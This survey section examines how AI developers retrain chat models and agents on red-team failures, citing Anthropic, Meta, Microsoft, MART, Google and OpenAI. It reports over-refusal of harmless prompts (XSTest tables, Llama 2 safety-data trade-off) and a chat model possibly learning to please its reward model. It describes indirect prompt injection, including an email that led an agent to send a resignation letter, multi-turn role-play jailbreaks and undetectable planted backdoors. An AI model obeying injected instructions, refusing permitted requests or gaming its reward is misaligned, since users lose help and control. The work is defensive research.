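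Verification is also hard to scale. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies such problems by worst-case difficulty. For ReLU networks, checking that the outputs stay within set limits is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample is easy to check, but no known method can efficiently prove for every network that none exists. Repair is in a higher class because it requires deciding whether some choice of weights works for all inputs at once. These are worst-case results, and verifiers do succeed on many small networks.

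In some cases, even a skilled red team's search is bound to fail. Wurm cites a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) that no efficient test can detect.

No verifier can currently prove that a chat model never gives harmful responses, because nobody has formally defined a harmful response. The developer can only search for failures with red-teamers, attack programs and judge models, and finding none puts only a statistical limit on the failure rate. The set of possible failures also changes when, for example, the developer gives the model a new tool or changes the policy on medical questions. Some answers that used to be right become wrong, and the cycle starts again.

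## How AI developers use red-team findings in later training

Several developers of chat models have described how they train on failures, and most combine elements of full retraining and patching. Meta, for example, trained one part of the Llama 3 system on every comparison it had collected and another part mainly on the newest ones. Developers usually disclose more about the data in each round than about the starting weights, and they rarely test their schedule against others.

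### Anthropic's weekly retraining

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early version of the cycle at Anthropic. Paid workers talked to a chat model and saw two possible responses at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response, while others acted as a red team and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train the chat model.

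About once a week, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture and trained new chat models against those. They call this "online" training, but say they trained a new model each round instead of continuing with the same one. The new models appear to have started from the same checkpoint, since the researchers measured progress against a single initial model with 52 billion parameters. This is full retraining from a fixed checkpoint, the most robust choice in the much smaller experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

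Anthropic kept using older models to collect data, letting workers talk to several models from different rounds at once. Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less varied, so comparisons from the newest model alone would have covered a narrow range.

To find out whether the newer comparisons helped, Bai and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses that mostly came from the earliest models. The other learned from about 15,000 of these and a similar number from each of two later batches. Workers clearly preferred the second model. But the experiment covered only helpfulness. And because both models trained on old data, it doesn't show how a model trained on only the newest comparisons would have done.

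Earlier in the project, the red-team comparisons led many of the models to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to how they collected the data. Red-teamers always chose the more harmful response, so the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply once a conversation had turned harmful. Using more ordinary prompts in reinforcement learning solved part of the problem, and the researchers planned to have workers choose the best response in future. Repeatedly retraining on stored failures has the same weakness if the store contains only bad responses.

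Ordinary data mattered for the reward model too. When trained only on red-team comparisons, it did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful response to an ordinary request. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the exact mix of red-team and ordinary data.

### How Llama 2 lost a skill

*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model that Meta trained on human feedback. For each version, Meta sampled several answers to every prompt from the most recent model, used a reward model to pick the best one and fine-tuned on those answers. Up to the third version, Meta used only samples from the previous version. The models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines.

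Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds. It reports that this improved the model considerably and addressed the lost skills, but gives no figures. It had noticed the problem by reading the model's poems rather than through a test score. The case shows that a model can lose an old skill when trained on only the newest round, but it is unclear how large the loss was or how completely the skill came back.

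A passage about sampling settings indicates that each new version started from the base model. If so, later training did not overwrite the third version's ability to rhyme, because that version never had the earlier versions' weights. It could learn their skills only from the second version's samples, and a skill with few good samples could easily weaken.

Meta's red teams had more than 350 members, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and creative writing. The company used data from their exercises both to fine-tune the chat model and to train the models that scored its answers. On average, a new candidate model resisted 90% of the prompts that had broken earlier ones. Across releases, the number of successful attacks per person per hour on the model with 7 billion parameters fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

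The 90% figure comes from a regression test on prompts that Meta may also have used in training, so about a tenth of the known failures remained even under favourable conditions. The attack rate comes from a new search for failures, which is harder to pass by memorizing old prompts. But it also depends on the attackers and could fall because they ran out of ideas.

Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affected refusals. It trained on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied how many of about 100,000 safety examples it added, from none to all. More safety data improved the safety scores and left average helpfulness unchanged, but the model refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called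 "Christmas Crack".

### Different data for each part of Llama 3

Meta trained the chat version of Llama 3 in six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three stages in each round, with different data and starting weights:

| Stage | Data | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | All comparisons collected so far | Pretrained model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Best of 10 to 30 sampled answers to each prompt, synthetic examples and a little human-written data | Pretrained model |
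| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Mainly the newest comparisons | Model from supervised fine-tuning |

Meta preferred the newest comparisons for DPO because their responses were closer to what the current model would write. Old comparisons probably stay useful longer for the reward model, since it has to score whatever the chat model writes, including mistakes from earlier rounds.

An old failure can thus influence the latest chat model even if it isn't in the DPO data. The reward model is trained on the old comparison, then helps choose the answers for supervised fine-tuning. This works only if the prompts in that stage can still elicit the mistake and at least one sampled answer avoids it.

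Supervised fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, and Meta describes the six rounds as repetitions of the same method. This suggests that each round restarted from the pretrained model, although Meta doesn't say so explicitly. Meta also doesn't specify how many fine-tuning examples it kept from earlier rounds. At each stage, it averaged the weights of several models trained with different data or settings, which makes it even harder to trace a fix to one round.

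Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can make the preferred response less probable, and two details of Meta's preference training are consistent with this. Meta added a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Meta also found that, for safety training, pairs of responses worked particularly well when their numerical representations were nearly perpendicular, meaning very dissimilar.

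Meta collected harmless prompts that closely resembled the attacks and used a higher share of them in the more difficult risk areas. The best mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to become about as safe, and smaller models were worse at telling attacks from harmless look-alikes. A developer who releases several sizes may therefore need a different mixture for each, even if all the models share one collection of failures.

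In Meta's tests, the final Llama 3 models' violation rates compared well with those of other developers' models. The test prompts are private and Meta does not name the competitors, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used red-team findings to train its Phi-3 models, which have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A red team that worked independently of the training team attacked each release candidate. Microsoft then built new datasets to address the weaknesses the red team found, mixed them with its other safety data and ordinary preference data, and used the mixture for both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). It trained several candidates on different versions of the data and tested them before sending one to the red team for the next round.

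Some of the safety data came from attacks on other companies' models. Microsoft used public datasets that included Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, and had GPT-4 write new responses for some of the public data. Writing new responses can get around the shortage of good answers that Anthropic had faced. Meta had already used Anthropic's red-team comparisons to train the safety reward model for Llama 2.

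After several rounds of fine-tuning, the Phi-3 models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. Microsoft credits the repeated cycle and argues that a single round would not have been enough. But Microsoft compared models with and without safety training, so the result measures the effect of all the safety data together. A fairer test of repetition would be to train one model once on the final dataset. Microsoft also doesn't say whether any of the test prompts were used in training.

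A separate public test, XSTest, showed the cost in refusals. It has 200 harmful prompts, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. The table gives the share of each that the models refused, in percent:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 75.0 | 23.2 |
| Phi-3-small, 7 billion | 96.5 | 26.4 |
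| Phi-3-medium, 14 billion | 79.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 81.5 | 2.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, but the size of this tradeoff varies widely. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only a fifth as many harmless ones, so Phi-3's safety does not fully explain its high refusal rates.

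Some weaknesses also remained in the next generation of models after this cycle. Phi-3.5-MoE usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-play over several turns still led it to produce harmful content in all four languages the red team tested, including English.

Microsoft writes that it "gradually fine-tuned" the models over the rounds, which could mean that each round continued from the previous round's model or restarted from the same checkpoint with a larger dataset. Microsoft does say that it used all its safety datasets in both training stages, and these presumably included the ones from earlier rounds.

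### Patching in four rounds

MART, in which Ge and colleagues patch the latest model on each round's prompts and its own best answers, shows what can happen without replay. They began with a 65-billion-parameter model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training. The table shows the share of responses that a reward model judged unsafe, in percent:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
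|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own test | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New attacks in that round | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

MART's results on both fixed tests improved in every round, with no sign of the forgetting that Dai and colleagues saw when they trained image networks on only the newest attack. A likely reason is that MART's attacker writes each batch by imitating successful attacks from the previous round. It learned to keep the same type of harm and style of attack, so earlier kinds of failure return in new words, which works somewhat like replay.

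An average can also hide failures that return after being fixed. On the researchers' 752-prompt test, the number of unsafe responses fell from 44 after the third round to 36 after the fourth. The fourth round might have fixed eight failures and broken nothing, or fixed 20 and brought back 12.

The share of unsafe responses on the researchers' test fell by about 85% over the four rounds when the reward model judged them, but by about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, when people did. The same reward model had helped to choose the training answers, so the chat model may partly have learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Helpfulness on the researchers' prompts was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, though it hardly changed on a public test.

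Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer found enough failures to train on. They expected further progress to require other attack methods or human red-teamers. They didn't test adding the old prompts to each round, so their results show that fine-tuning on the newest failures worked here, but not whether including the old ones would have worked better.

### Training agents against hidden instructions

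Agents that read emails and web pages are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used such failures to train Gemini 2.5.

The researchers first generated many conversations in which the model uses tools such as email while private information is in view. Attack programs then found many thousands of hidden instructions that made the model leak this information. To get a correct response for each failure, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and let the model try again. They kept only responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

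A model wrote these answers itself, so the training data stayed close to its usual behaviour, which lowers the risk of damaging other abilities. Gemini 2.5 was trained on the conversations without the added warning, and also with reinforcement learning against attacks.

The researchers trained on attacks that misused the email tool and kept a calendar tool for testing. They then ran three automated attack methods afresh against the new model. The table compares their success rates with those against Gemini 2.0, in percent:

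| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method in ordinary language | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Second method in ordinary language | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Method using random-looking text | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%. The defence against random-looking text carried over completely to the calendar tool, but the most successful ordinary-language attack still worked there almost every time.

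Gemini 2.5 appeared much more robust when tested with old attacks. Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They point out that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks.

A warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of the most successful attack on the calendar tool far more than training did. The warning lowered the rate from 100% to 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But because it tells the model not to reveal private information, it could also hinder users who want to share theirs.

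Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and the researchers had found that models which follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training data. The account of the training doesn't cover whether Gemini 2.5 used failures from still earlier models, or whether the next Gemini would train on these again.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a similar loop for the agent in its web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. This attacker can propose a hidden instruction, simulate the agent's response and revise it several times. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers don't. In one case, it produced an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's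 chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI writes that it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker and prioritizes attacks that still succeed. This training produced a new checkpoint, which all Atlas users received. The company doesn't say which weights it starts from or what it does with old attacks, and it doesn't report any success rates.

"Continuously" could mean that OpenAI keeps training the latest agent, which would be patching, or that it trains each new agent from the same earlier checkpoint against a stronger attacker. The effect of the priority rule depends on which attacks OpenAI tests. If it regularly runs all known attacks, an old one that starts working again will go back into training, much as in selective replay. If it tests only new attacks, the rule means training on the newest failures, and OpenAI might not notice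 when an old attack works again.

OpenAI also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions, neither of which requires changing the weights. It doesn't expect to ever solve prompt injection completely, so the loop is meant to make attacks harder and more expensive.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning for its browser agent too. It places hidden instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognizing and refusing them. With Claude Opus 4.5, the company reported an attack success rate of about 1%, which it still considers a meaningful risk. Anthropic also runs separate filters that scan untrusted content before it can affect Claude's behaviour, so a low attack success rate for the whole product can't show how much the training contributed.

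### System cards in 2026

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company had largely dealt with some safety weaknesses by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's chat site. Anthropic was also working to address them in the training of future models.

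Like a filter update, a new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but it protects only people who use the model with that prompt. Another company's product built on the same model would need its own instructions until a newly trained model was released. If Anthropic trains the fix into a future model, it should test that model without the extra instructions, because they could prevent the failure even if the training didn't work.

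Other statements in system cards are less specific about training. In April, Anthropic wrote that its findings on Claude Mythos Preview would inform the release of future models and their safeguards. Such findings can change a release decision or a filter without entering a training set. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports updating its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new kinds of attack. Better tests can supply new failures for training, but this update only changes which failures the company looks for.

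### Comparing the published methods

The accounts from 2022 to 2024 are more specific about data and starting weights than OpenAI's and Google's from 2025. The makers of large chat models that give enough detail to identify the starting weights seem to have returned to an early checkpoint in each round. Sangfor also restarts from a base model when it updates its much smaller filter. MART, a research method, is the only case here that clearly continued from the previous round's model. These few cases can't establish what most developers do now, since companies choose what to publish and may have changed their methods.

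In the table, "stated" means the developer gives the answer directly, "inferred" means the answer follows from other details, and "undisclosed" means the account of the training does not include an answer.

| System | Old data in later rounds | Starting weights | What the developer trains | Reported result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Old comparisons mixed with new ones (stated) | Same early checkpoint (inferred) | Reward model and chat model (stated) | Workers preferred a model trained on newer data (stated) | Equal-data test for harmlessness (undisclosed) |
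| Llama 2, 2023 | Samples from the last round only up to version 3, then the best from all rounds (stated) | Base model (stated in passing) | Reward models and chat model (stated) | New versions resisted 90% of earlier successful attacks (stated) | Size of the lost and recovered skill (undisclosed) |
| MART, 2023 | None for the chat model (stated) | Last model (stated) | Chat model and attacker (stated) | Unsafe responses fell from 17.2% to 8.0% in human ratings (stated) | Result with old prompts added (undisclosed) |
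| Llama 3, 2024 | All comparisons for the reward model, mainly the newest for DPO (stated) | Pretrained model in every round (inferred) | Reward model and chat model (stated) | Violation rates compared well with competitors' (stated) | Share of old fine-tuning examples (undisclosed) |
| Phi-3, 2024 | All safety datasets so far (inferred) | Undisclosed | Chat model (stated) | 75% fewer harmful responses to red-team prompts (stated) | Overlap between training and test prompts (undisclosed) |
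| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Main model (stated) | Average success of new attacks fell from 89% to 42% (inferred from stated rates) | Effect of the attack data alone (undisclosed) |
| ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | Priority for attacks that still work (stated), other old attacks undisclosed | Undisclosed | Browser agent and attacker (stated) | New checkpoint released to all users (stated) | Attack success before and after (undisclosed) |
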